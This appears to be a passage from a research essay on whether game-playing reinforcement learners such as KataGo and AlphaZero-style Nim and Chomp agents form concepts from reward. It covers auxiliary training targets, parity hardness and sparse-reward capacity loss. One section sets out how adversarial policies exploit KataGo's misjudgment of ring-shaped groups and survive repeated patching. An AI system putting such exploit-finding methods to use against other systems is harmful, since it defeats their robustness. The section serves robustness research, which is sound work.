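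Half of the positions were escapes, so guessing would score 50 percent. The 59 percent is not directly comparable with that rate, because Ju and colleagues counted every uncertain prediction as wrong. Comparing the two networks shows that, with the same training data, a change in architecture can make ladders much easier to read from a network. It gives no evidence about reward, because both networks learned from human games.

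### KataGo's extra inputs and targets

KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, avoids most of the problem. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a network whose input marks which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder and which moves would catch the opponent in one. The input also marks stones with one, two or three liberties. KataGo's skill with ladders is therefore not evidence that reward can create the concept, because ordinary code finds the ladders and passes them to the network.

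Wu's changes to the training targets say more about reward. AlphaZero's value network learns from one result per game, but in Go that result follows from finer facts, namely who owns each point at the end and by how much the winner is ahead. KataGo has to predict these too. The loss for ownership is

L_own = −w Σ_l Σ_p o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

Here o(l, p) is 1 if player p owns point l at the end of the game, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it. The network's prediction is ô(l, p), and the weight w is 1.5 divided by the number of points on the board. A 19 × 19 game supplies 361 ownership labels in addition to the result. For the score, one term rewards a high predicted probability for the exact final score difference, and another reduces the penalty for near misses.

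Wu illustrates the benefit with a game that a player loses by misjudging one region of the board. The result alone doesn't show which part of the position caused the loss. With ownership labels, the network's largest errors fall on that region, so training can correct the relevant features with fewer examples. Wu suggests this should help whenever a result is a sum or a logical combination of smaller events.

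Wu measured the effect with shorter training runs of about two days, each without one component, and estimated their strength from about 147,000 games. The table gives ratings after equal amounts of self-play computation. The last column shows how much more training each reduced version needed to match the full system's rating.

| Component removed | Elo rating | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00× |
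| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65× |
| Layers that summarize the whole board | 1153 | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1168 | 1.55× |
| Prediction of the opponent's next move | 1255 | 1.30× |

The 190-point gap in the second row means the full system would score about 75 percent against the version without the extra targets. The benefit lasted to the end of these runs, when the programs were already about as strong as human professionals. Wu removed the ladder inputs together with all the other Go-specific features, so the 1.55 in the fourth row does not measure the value of the ladder inputs alone.

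This is close to a direct experiment on the density of feedback. The labels come from the program's own finished games and the rules of Go, so they add no human strategy, and winning remains the goal. Denser feedback made learning considerably faster, as the restricted claim predicts, but the network also learned without it, as the strong claim predicts. Wu measured playing strength rather than particular concepts, so the runs can't show whether the extra targets led to any concept that would not have formed without them.

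The labels can also be wrong, because they record who ended up owning a point in self-play, which is not always who would own it with best play. If both sides misjudge a group in the same way, the labels can confirm the mistake. The exact labels researchers have used in the game of Chomp do not have this problem.

### Groups that form a ring

A group of stones is alive if its owner can prevent its capture whatever the opponent does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo often misjudges whether a group is alive when the group forms a circle around enemy stones.

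They found the flaw by training an adversary, a program that learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's tree search could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. After the researchers blocked that tactic and trained again, the new adversary learned to get KataGo to build a circular group, then surround the group from outside and capture it. Training took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

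The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which the researchers estimate is enough to play much better than any human. The adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Human amateurs beat the adversary, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than a better way to play Go.

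For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at over 99 percent. The estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero, another open-source program, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

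KataGo had trained on ownership labels for every point of every game, so a lack of dense feedback doesn't explain the error. More likely, self-play seldom or never produced the relevant positions. To learn from results that a circular group can die, the network needs games in which one does. In self-play, that requires one side to spend many moves surrounding a group that its own value network rates as safe. A search guided by the same network will give those moves few simulations, so neither player is likely to attack the group or be punished for leaving it undefended. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, likewise suspect that playing only against an opponent with identical reasoning discourages exploration.

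A weakness in a complicated corner opening supports this explanation. KataGo's training included hand-made positions to correct it. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program without those positions, and the weakness seems to have come back, according to their game collection, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

### How the networks might judge life and death

Missing positions explain why nothing corrected the error, but not why the networks generalized wrongly when people can apply what they know about ordinary groups to circular ones. KataGo's developer has suggested that convolutional networks learn a local procedure for judging whether a group is alive, and that it fails on larger groups. For example, a network might pass an estimate of the group's safety from each stone to its neighbors. In a line of stones, the estimates would stop at the ends, but in a ring they could keep circulating,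 and the network could count the same source of safety more than once. Nobody has shown that KataGo does this.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a discussion of Leela Zero's network, mentions positions where the program fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture. This suggests that the network uses rules of thumb that usually work, instead of a correct method for counting liberties. Miscounting explains KataGo's errors less fully, because its input marks groups with three or fewer liberties.

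Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a circular position with those on a position where a single changed stone broke the circle. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training on circular positions changed the same channels in a similar way. So the network processes closed and broken circles differently, and the error may arise in a small part of it, but the researchers did not change these channels to see whether KataGo's judgment improved.

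If convolution were the whole cause, a transformer should not have the problem. Results from Ju and colleagues' mixed network partly support this idea. Starting from 24 positions that already contained circular groups, the original adversary won 70 percent of its games against the convolutional network and 24 percent against the mixed one. The mean squared error in predicting who owned the stones fell from 2.58 to 1.07. That is still slightly worse than always predicting 0, for "undecided", which would score 1 because the true values are +1 and −1.

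Ju and colleagues' adversary had never trained against their network. Tseng and colleagues ran a stricter test by training an adversary specifically against a pure transformer that had reached the level of top human players through self-play. That adversary won 78 percent of games with another circular attack, even when the transformer ran 65,536 simulations per move. An architecture that passes information more easily across the board may therefore make the known attack less effective without giving the network a correct concept of life and death.

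### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions with circular groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In one test, it lost all 50 games to a May 2023 network that used only 32 simulations per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and it began to win again with a slightly different circular attack.

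Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later networks and also tried a more thorough fix. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table shows the results of circular attacks by an adversary trained against each program. The 27 percent figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*.

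| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rise from 47 to 65 percent doesn't mean that KataGo got worse, since the adversaries differed and some trained for longer. Within each round of the longer repair, KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, usually winning more than 95 percent of games at 256 simulations, but it remained vulnerable to the next one. The circles varied in size, location and the stones they enclosed, which hardly matters to a human defender.

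The nine rounds did make attacks harder. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the repaired program's computation, won 81 percent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of mistake. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needed to recapture a stone, but the rule against repeating a position forbade it. The network made this mistake even though its input marks such moves as illegal.

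These tests cover KataGo networks up to May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ladders and adversarial attacks as evidence of imperfections in programs trained like AlphaZero. It proposes judging such programs against exact solutions to life-and-death problems, which would avoid relying on another network's evaluations.

### Missing concept, proxy or too few examples

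Tseng and colleagues describe the failure as the lack of a concept of circular shapes, which amateurs easily learn. But a player with a correct concept of whether a group can be captured, whatever its shape, wouldn't need a special concept of circles to defend these groups. KataGo evaluates most groups well enough to beat professionals, so it probably has a proxy that matches the correct concept on nearly all the groups that arise in self-play.

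A shortage of examples explains why the proxy survived the original training, but it explains less about why the repairs fell short. When 18 percent of games were against an adversary, KataGo had many chances to learn that circular groups can die. But those games lacked variety, because each round added only one adversary. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still succeed, but producing the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

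A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo almost has the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or has many small errors that new adversaries will keep finding. The repairs fit the second possibility better, because each one seems to have extended the proxy to the circular groups in the new training games without replacing it with a general rule.

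The original error is weak evidence against the strong claim, because KataGo was trained to beat copies of itself, and those copies did not attack circular groups. During the repairs, it had to beat opponents that did. A partly right judgment could already save some games, so KataGo could probably learn from the feedback. Both claims imply that the concept will form under those conditions. KataGo instead learned only enough to beat the current adversary, so a defender of either claim has to argue that nine rounds were too few or that the attacks were too similar.

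## Nim and Chomp: rules that self-play fails to learn

Nobody has written down a complete rule for whether a group in Go can survive, so it is hard to say exactly which concept KataGo lacks. In Nim, the rule for winning fits in a sentence, and a short program can check an agent's choice in every position. The rule also depends on parity, and an agent gets no reward for learning only part of it. Nim therefore comes closer than chess, Hex, Sokoban or Go to a case where the strong and restricted claims have different implications.

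### The nim-sum

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style agent on three boards, the smallest of which has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, written [1, 3, 5, 7, 9].

To find the winning move, a player writes each heap's size in binary and counts the ones in every column. The nim-sum has a 1 wherever that count is odd.

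| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum here is 1001 in binary, or 9. Whenever the nim-sum is not zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. On this board the only such move is to take the whole last heap, which leaves [1, 3, 5, 7], with an even number of 1s in every binary column.

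The rule works because a move changes only one heap. If every column is even, changing any digit of one heap makes that column odd, so a player who faces a nim-sum of zero must leave a nonzero one. If some column is odd, the player can choose a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and shrink it to a size that makes every column even. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

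Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players always have the same moves available, unlike in chess, where each player moves only their own pieces. According to the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's Grundy number, and the player to move loses if that number is zero. A learner that struggles with Nim could therefore struggle with many other games, though few of them have a rule as short as the nim-sum.

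### Why parity gives no partial credit

When every heap has a single counter, the player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd. If one heap is equally likely to be present or gone, someone who has counted all the others has a 50 percent chance of predicting the winner. In chess, by contrast, a player who couldn't see one corner of the board could usually still tell who was ahead.

The same holds for a network's internal features. If each of d bits is coded as +1 or −1, their parity is the product p = x₁x₂…x_d. When a feature g ignores the bit x_i, the average of g·p over random inputs is the average of x_i, which is zero, multiplied by the average of the product of g and the other bits. So a feature that computes the parity of 29 of 30 bits is no more correlated with the parity of all 30 than a constant is.

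Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a related result about the gradient itself. Their target is the parity of some unknown subset of d bits, chosen at random from the 2^d possible subsets. They asked how much the gradient varies from one target to another, and found

variance of the gradient ≤ G(w)² / 2^d

where w is the network's current parameters and G(w)² is a bound on the average squared size of the derivatives of its output. With a squared-error loss, for example, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with those derivatives. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, and a function cannot correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated targets. Its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most its own average square, so a typical parity gets only a 2^d-th part. At 30 bits, 2^d is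 about a billion, and the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is correct.

The bound holds for any architecture. In an experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent every parity of its inputs. With inputs of around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing in a reasonable time.

However, the bound applies to a learner that must discover which parity is the target, while the rule of Nim never changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a parity fixed in advance need not be hard, since a suitable network is known to learn the parity of all its inputs. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) addresses this case. A network with one hidden layer of k + 1 units can compute any fixed parity of k bits, but the paper proves that gradient descent with added random noise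 needs a number of steps exponential in k to find anything useful. At nearly all random settings of the parameters, the gradient is so small that the noise obscures it.

The theorem covers one simple type of network and a simplified loss, and with ordinary settings it applies only to parities of hundreds of bits. The largest board Zhou and Riis tested has 49 counters. Shoshani and Shamir also note that gradient descent can learn any parity if the architecture is contrived enough. So these results explain why networks tend to fail at parity, but they don't prove that an agent must fail at Nim on boards this small.

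### Conditions under which networks learn parity

Networks can learn a parity that involves only a few of the input bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained various networks on the parity of k bits hidden among n. On small problems, the networks learned after roughly n^O(k) steps, which is manageable if k is small. Their accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then jumped. The networks were improving gradually rather than finding the answer by luck. According to the theoretical analysis, each step slightly strengthened the relevant features, but this progress was not visible in the loss or the error rate.

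This complicates the idea of learnable feedback, because the gradient can slightly favor a partly learned parity even if it scores no better. It also means that a defender of the strong claim can reasonably answer any flat learning curve by saying that the jump might come later.

Whether a network learns parity also depends on the lengths of the strings it trains on. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) describes an earlier challenge from OpenAI that used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory. The LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings of exactly 50 bits, but succeeded with the same number of strings of random lengths from 1 to 50. The short strings are easy, and what the network learns from them carries over to the longer ones.

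Nim also produces easy examples, because the board empties as the game goes on. But self-play labels each position with the result of the game, and while both players are weak, that label is often wrong. Zhou and Riis imitated this by training an LSTM on a mixture of easy and hard strings, some with wrong labels. The share of wrong labels shrank as the network improved, as it would in successful self-play. With 20-bit strings, the network could learn even when 45 percent of the labels were wrong at the start, but with 100-bit strings it failed when more than 5 percent were.

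Labels for intermediate steps can help even more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images at once, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The network had to report whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. When they trained it only on that answer, it learned more slowly as they added images, and eventually it did not learn at all. When they also trained its first stage to report the slope in each image, it learned much faster. They trained the version without slope labels for 20,000 steps and the version with them for only 2,500. The task was the same, so the extra feedback made the difference, as the restricted claim predicts.

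### Self-play on five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis built their Nim agent around an LSTM with 128 memory units, shared by the policy and value networks. The input represents each counter as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is gone. They first released the study in 2022, and the journal *Machine Learning* published a revised version in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026).

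They scored the value network by whether it gave a positive value to won positions and a negative value to lost ones. They tested every position on the five-heap board and 10,000 random positions on each of the larger boards. The last column of the table comes from counting the positions whose nim-sum is zero.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network | Score for always answering "won" |
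|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just above 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | near 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis read the first three columns as a decline from good evaluation to guesswork. Accuracy does decline, but the last column suggests that evaluation may not have been good even on the smallest board. Only 384 of that board's 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that rated every position as won would also score 90 percent. The network did correctly rate [1, 3, 5, 7] as lost, but that position follows the best opening move and must have come up constantly in training. Accuracy on the lost positions alone would show much better whether the network had learned the nim-sum.

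On seven heaps, the network did not even learn that most positions are won. Self-play does little to teach this, because the players alternate and one of them loses, so about half of the positions in the training games are labelled "lost". The policy network also did worse on seven heaps than on five. It chose a winning move much more often than a random policy on five heaps, but hardly more often on seven.

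The agents nevertheless got better at beating their predecessors, at least at first. The five-heap agent's rating rose quickly, the six-heap agent's rose more slowly, and the seven-heap agent's stalled after about 420 rounds of training. To describe this gap between results and knowledge, Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery: a champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, while an expert finds the best move in any position that legal play can reach.

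Their clearest example is a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap, which leaves an even number of single counters and makes every later move forced. An agent can become a champion by memorizing that opening. An expert must also know what to do when the heap of two remains and any number of the single counters are gone, which requires knowing the parity of those left. A reward for winning from the starting position therefore doesn't always require the rule, and the strong claim's prediction that an agent will learn the rule applies only where the reward requires it.

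Some errors occurred close to the starting position. In [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], the only winning move takes seven counters from the last heap. The five-heap agent's policy network assigned 97.4 percent probability to taking eight, which loses. Tree search did not correct this. The winning move got one visit in a search of 65,536 simulations and about nine in a search of more than four million. A single visit obtains the value network's estimate of the resulting position, and a favorable estimate would have led to more visits, so the value network probably misjudged that position as well.

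Search did rescue the six-heap agent in [1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10], where the policy network also preferred losing moves but with less confidence. The winning move, taking the whole last heap, received 54 percent of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99 percent after four million. At the start of the seven-heap game, neither network offered any guidance. The policy network spread its probability almost evenly over the 49 legal moves, and the value network rated the outcomes near zero. After four million simulations, two of the three winning moves had about 1 percent of the visits each. (For the third, Zhou and Riis list taking seven counters from the heap of nine, but the nim-sum shows that the winning move there is to take three.)

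A related experiment with Leela is weaker evidence, because only one of the program's two networks went wrong and search quickly corrected the error. Zhou and Riis analyzed a chess position built to expose the problem. The pawn moves on one side of the board imitate Nim with heaps of three and two, where a player may take only one or two counters at a time. On the other side, whoever has to move loses. White wins by advancing a pawn to c4. Leela's policy network gave this move a probability of 20.7 percent and gave a losing pawn move 50.4 percent. But its value network already rated White's chance after the correct move at 90.3 percent, and search preferred that move after visiting three positions.

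### A lookup table and a game without parity

To find out whether self-play or the neural network caused the failure, Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments. In one, they replaced the five-heap agent's networks with lookup tables that store a separate policy and value for every position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The tables reached about 80 percent accuracy, which was about twice the network's accuracy for the policy and close to its accuracy for the value.

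The policy result is good evidence that self-play and search produced useful targets on this board, since a learner that only averaged the targets for each position could find most of the winning moves. The network did worse with the same kind of targets. However, a table needs no partial credit because it stores each position separately, and it has no concept to apply to new positions.

The value result fits less well with the explanation Zhou and Riis prefer. Deciding who wins requires the nim-sum, so if parity were the network's main problem, the table should have had a clear advantage in predicting values too. They suggest that values are easier to generalize than moves, but so few positions on the board are lost that neither score is much evidence about parity. They also ran this control only on five heaps, where the value network already scored high. The worst failure was on seven heaps,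 where a table would need far more games just to visit each position.

In the other control, played on the same board, one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with no counters left to take loses, so the best strategy is to take one counter per turn. The same kind of agent learned this within ten rounds of training.

That result rules out a simple fault in the program, but it is a poor test of parity because this game is also easier in every other respect. Taking one counter is best in every position, so an agent can learn the strategy using almost no information about the board. A better control would be a game in which the right move depends on all the heaps but a rough estimate still helps, such as one in which the larger total wins and the moves interact.

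### Small networks, little training and a difficult encoding

Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that an AlphaZero-style agent can't master Nim. They ran 50, 60 or 100 simulations per move, depending on the board, while AlphaZero used 800. They collected 100 games for each update of the networks and reported the five-heap accuracy after 500 rounds of training. If the seven-heap run was about as long, it used about 50,000 games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess.

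The lack of training matters more on the larger boards. On five heaps, 50,000 games of about 10 moves each would visit each position 130 times on average. On seven heaps, the same number of games, at about 16 moves each, would visit each position little more than once on average. An agent that only memorized positions would show the same decline from five heaps to seven, so the decline alone isn't enough to tell whether more training would have produced the rule.

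One could test this by training the seven-heap agent on about five million games, which would match the five-heap agent's visits per position and is still only about an eighth of AlphaZero's chess games. The value network should then also be tested on boards with an eighth heap, which an LSTM can process, so that memorized positions would not help. A pass would considerably strengthen the case for the strong claim, while a failure would at least make it less convincing to reply that the agent needs more training.

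Network size is probably not the obstacle on the small boards. Zhou and Riis (2023) found that an LSTM with only 16 units could learn the parity of 20 random bits from correct labels. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network with 4,323 parameters that plays three-heap Nim perfectly with up to seven counters in each heap. Its designers calculated the weights instead of training them, and checked that it never loses from any of the 448 winning positions. A tiny network can therefore express the rule at this size, but it is still an open question whether a network can learn it through training.

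The encoding of the board may have made the task much harder. The input shows every counter separately, so the ones digit of the nim-sum is the parity of all 49 counters on the seven-heap board. If the input gave each heap's size in binary, the four digits of the nim-sum would be parities of three, five, six and seven bits, which are short enough for networks to learn. Zhou and Riis argue that the encoding did no harm, because the agent mastered the game with separately owned heaps with the same encoding. But that game doesn't require the binary digits of a heap's size, so success at it can't show whether the encoding hides them. Switching to binary would also give the agent part of the answer, since the person who chose it would already know that binary matters.

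The order of the heaps does not matter in Nim, but an LSTM reads them in sequence and has to learn this. Zhou and Riis acknowledge the mismatch in their 2023 study and cite work in which recurrent networks trained to ignore input order learned the parity of up to 100 bits. A different architecture might succeed where theirs failed, just as transformer layers made it easier for Go networks to read ladders.

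### Riis's remedy: showing the previous position

In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) tried to explain the failure with circuit complexity theory. A network with a fixed number of layers and fixed-precision weights belongs to AC⁰, the class of circuits with fixed depth and polynomial size. No circuit family in this class can compute parity for inputs of every length, so no such network design can play Nim perfectly at every board size from the current position alone.

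That argument is about boards that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a perfect network for seven heaps. It also assumes a fixed number of processing steps, but the LSTM in the experiments takes one step per input item, so it takes more steps on larger boards. In a 2026 revision, retitled *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis accepts that AC⁰ "does not characterise practical learnability".

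The proposed remedy is to show the network the previous position along with the current one. Suppose an agent has just left [1, 3, 5, 7], whose nim-sum is zero, and the opponent reduces the last heap from 7 to 4. Only that heap has changed, so the agent can get the new nim-sum, 3, from 7 and 4 without computing a parity over the entire board. It can then restore zero by taking the whole heap of three.

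This worked in supervised experiments. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an online demonstration of Riis's idea, compares a model that is given one position with a model that is given two. The one-position model stays near chance, while the two-position model can learn the local repair. Riis conceded in 2024 that getting the method to work in practice was an open challenge, and the revised paper still offers no guarantee that training will succeed.

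The remedy also bypasses the missing concept instead of teaching it. An agent that relies on the remedy must know that the earlier position had a nim-sum of zero. It can then hold on to a win, and so could become a champion, but it can't judge an arbitrary position as an expert would.

### Exact labels in Chomp and Connect Four

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tried both extra positions and better feedback. One of their games was Chomp, an impartial game played on a rectangle of squares. A player chooses a square and removes it together with every remaining square below it, to its right, or both. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses.

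A program can solve small Chomp boards by calculating Grundy numbers backward from the end. A position's Grundy number is the smallest non-negative whole number that is not the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. When only the poisoned square is left, the number is 0. With one extra square beside it, the player can move to a position with the number 0, so the number is 1. An L of three squares leads only to positions with the number 1, so its number is 0 and the player to move loses. The winning move on a 2 × 2 board is therefore to take the square diagonally opposite the poison, which leaves that L.

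The same idea wins on every square board. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with the matching move in the other. In the games that Kong and colleagues print, an agent trained with standard AlphaZero found this strategy on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards and made no mistakes. On 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 boards, the agent usually made a mistake on the first move.

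Board size can't explain the difference, since a 10 × 10 board has more squares than a 9 × 10 one. Copying is a simple rule that an agent can practice on short arms and extend to longer ones, much as the Sokoban agent extended its routes. Nobody knows a comparably simple strategy for larger rectangular boards in general. There may be no compact concept for the agent to find, so the result is less clear than it would be for Nim.

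Kong and colleagues then added a third term to AlphaZero's loss:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ L_aux

For each position that an exact solver can label, L_aux is −Σ q(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the policy network's probability for move a and q puts nearly all its weight on the moves the solver rates best. The constant λ scales this term. Self-play, tree search and the reward stay the same. In a separate version without labels, the network received the three most recent positions as input instead of one.

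The table gives the share of moves that agreed with the solver. The researchers measured this in 60 full games for each version and in a small sample of positions reached by random moves.

| Game and test | Standard training | Three positions as input | Exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9 × 10, full games | 61% | 48% | 95% |
| Chomp 9 × 10, sampled positions | 50% | 18% | 100% |
| Chomp 10 × 11, full games | 47% | 46% | 100% |
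| Chomp 10 × 11, sampled positions | 40% | 29% | 83% |
| Connect Four, full games | 79% | not tested | 85% |
| Connect Four, sampled positions | 59% | not tested | 77% |

The extra positions did not help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues give the plausible reason that a move in Nim changes one heap, so two successive positions show the change in the nim-sum, while a move in Chomp removes a whole region and has no such simple effect. They add that their result doesn't contradict Riis's argument about Nim.

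The labels helped much more. With them, an agent that had erred in every game on the 10 × 11 board made no mistakes in 60 games. This is close to champion play without expert play. The first player always kept the win, so the second player never had a winning move to find, and the games covered only a narrow range of positions. In positions reached at random, the agent erred in six of 35. With so few positions, the true rate of agreement could be between about 67 and 92 percent. The pattern was reversed on the 9 × 10 board, where the agent made no mistakes in 34 sampled positions but erred in 26 of the 60 full games, so the gap between the two tests may partly reflect chance.

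One of the printed 9 × 10 games illustrates why AlphaZero learned so little from the ordinary reward. The first player had a winning position on each of its first five turns but made mistakes and lost. AlphaZero's training would label those five positions as lost and three of the second player's losing positions as won, so eight of the game's 23 positions would get the wrong label. Across all the standard 9 × 10 games, only 3 percent of losing positions were labeled as won, but Kong and colleagues did not report how many winning positions were labeled as lost.

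The training was again small. Each Chomp agent played 7,000 games, and the researchers repeated every run with only three random seeds. The network was large enough to play full games on the 10 × 11 board perfectly, since it could learn to do so from the same number of games when trained with the successful labels. Under standard training, it needed a better signal or many more games from which to extract one.

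Connect Four, in which players drop discs into columns and try to line up four, is not an impartial game. Even with the solver's answers, agreement in full games rose only from 79 to 85 percent, and all 60 games contained mistakes. The problem here was probably too little training or capacity, so the agent's errors under ordinary reward are weak evidence that the reward was unlearnable.

A defender of the strong claim can also object that the labels contain the answer. A network trained to copy a solver's moves is no longer learning from reward alone, and it may have memorized the moves without representing the Grundy number. Kong and colleagues did not probe its activations to check. Their experiment shows that better feedback can produce the right play in Chomp, as the restricted claim predicts, but that feedback came from a program that had already solved the game. A fairer test for Nim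 or Chomp would use targets that an agent could work out from the rules and its own play, like KataGo's ownership targets, which came from its own finished games.

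## Atari games in which reward is rare

Every game of Nim or Chomp has a winner, so even an agent that never learns the rule gets a result from each game. But in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can play for hours without scoring. The player moves through a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. To earn the first points, the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder to a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.

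The blind cliff walk is a toy problem that illustrates why rare rewards make learning difficult. At each step, the agent chooses between an action that moves it forward and one that drops it off the cliff and sends it back to the start. It gets a reward only at the end of the cliff. If the walk takes 20 steps, an agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs about a million episodes on average to see its first reward. With 40 steps, it would need about a trillion. By contrast, two chess programs that move at random still produce a result in every game.

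The cliff walk also differs from Nim, where a partly right rule may predict the winner no better than a guess. On a 20-step cliff, an agent that chooses correctly 55 percent of the time instead of 50 succeeds almost seven times as often, but still only once in about 156,000 episodes. After 10,000 episodes, an agent following either policy will probably have received no reward, so it can't tell which policy is better.

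### What a network learns from zeros

An agent that receives no reward still trains. Many Atari agents use Q-learning, in which a network estimates Q(x, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state x. Training moves each estimate toward the target

r + γ max Q(x′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, x′ is the next state, and γ (often 0.99) discounts later rewards. The maximum is over the next actions a′. When r is always zero, the target is only 99 percent of the network's own highest estimate for the next state. The estimates therefore shrink toward zero, which is the correct prediction for an agent that never scores.

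A network can predict zero everywhere without distinguishing a ladder from a skull. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what this does to the network's features, the activations of its last hidden layer. They apply a theorem about a simplified network with very many output units, whose weights stay fixed. If the reward is always zero, the features at time t are

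Φ_t = exp(−t(I − γP)) Φ_0

Each row of Φ holds the features of one state, P contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and I is the identity matrix. Every feature decays to zero, but at different rates. A feature with the same value in every state decays at the rate 1 − γ, or 0.01. A feature whose expected value halves with each step of play decays at the rate 1 − 0.5γ, or about 0.5, which is 50 times as fast. Many differences between states therefore disappear long before the features do.

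Real networks also adjust their output weights, so the theorem is only a guide. But they have a further weakness. Many of their units output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit stuck at zero for every state has no gradient to bring it back.

### Capacity loss

Lyle and colleagues call this damage "capacity loss" and measure it in two ways. In one, they train a saved copy of the agent's network for a fixed number of steps to reproduce the outputs of a random network, then record the remaining error. In most of the games tested, copies saved later in training had modestly higher error.

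The other measure, feature rank, takes less computation. The researchers collect the features of n = 5,000 states in a matrix Φ and count the singular values of Φ/√n above 0.01. This count is roughly the number of independent patterns in the features, so it limits how many different predictions the network can make by changing only its output layer. Feature rank fell consistently only in games with rare reward, although a wider test found some decline in most Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the collapse was worst in an agent with many output units that all had to predict zero, as expected from the theorem. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one agent's features collapsed, and it solved the game only after they had recovered.

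Lyle and colleagues' remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), adds ten outputs g_i to the network and this term to the loss:

Σ_i (g_i(x; θ) − β g_i(x; θ₀))²

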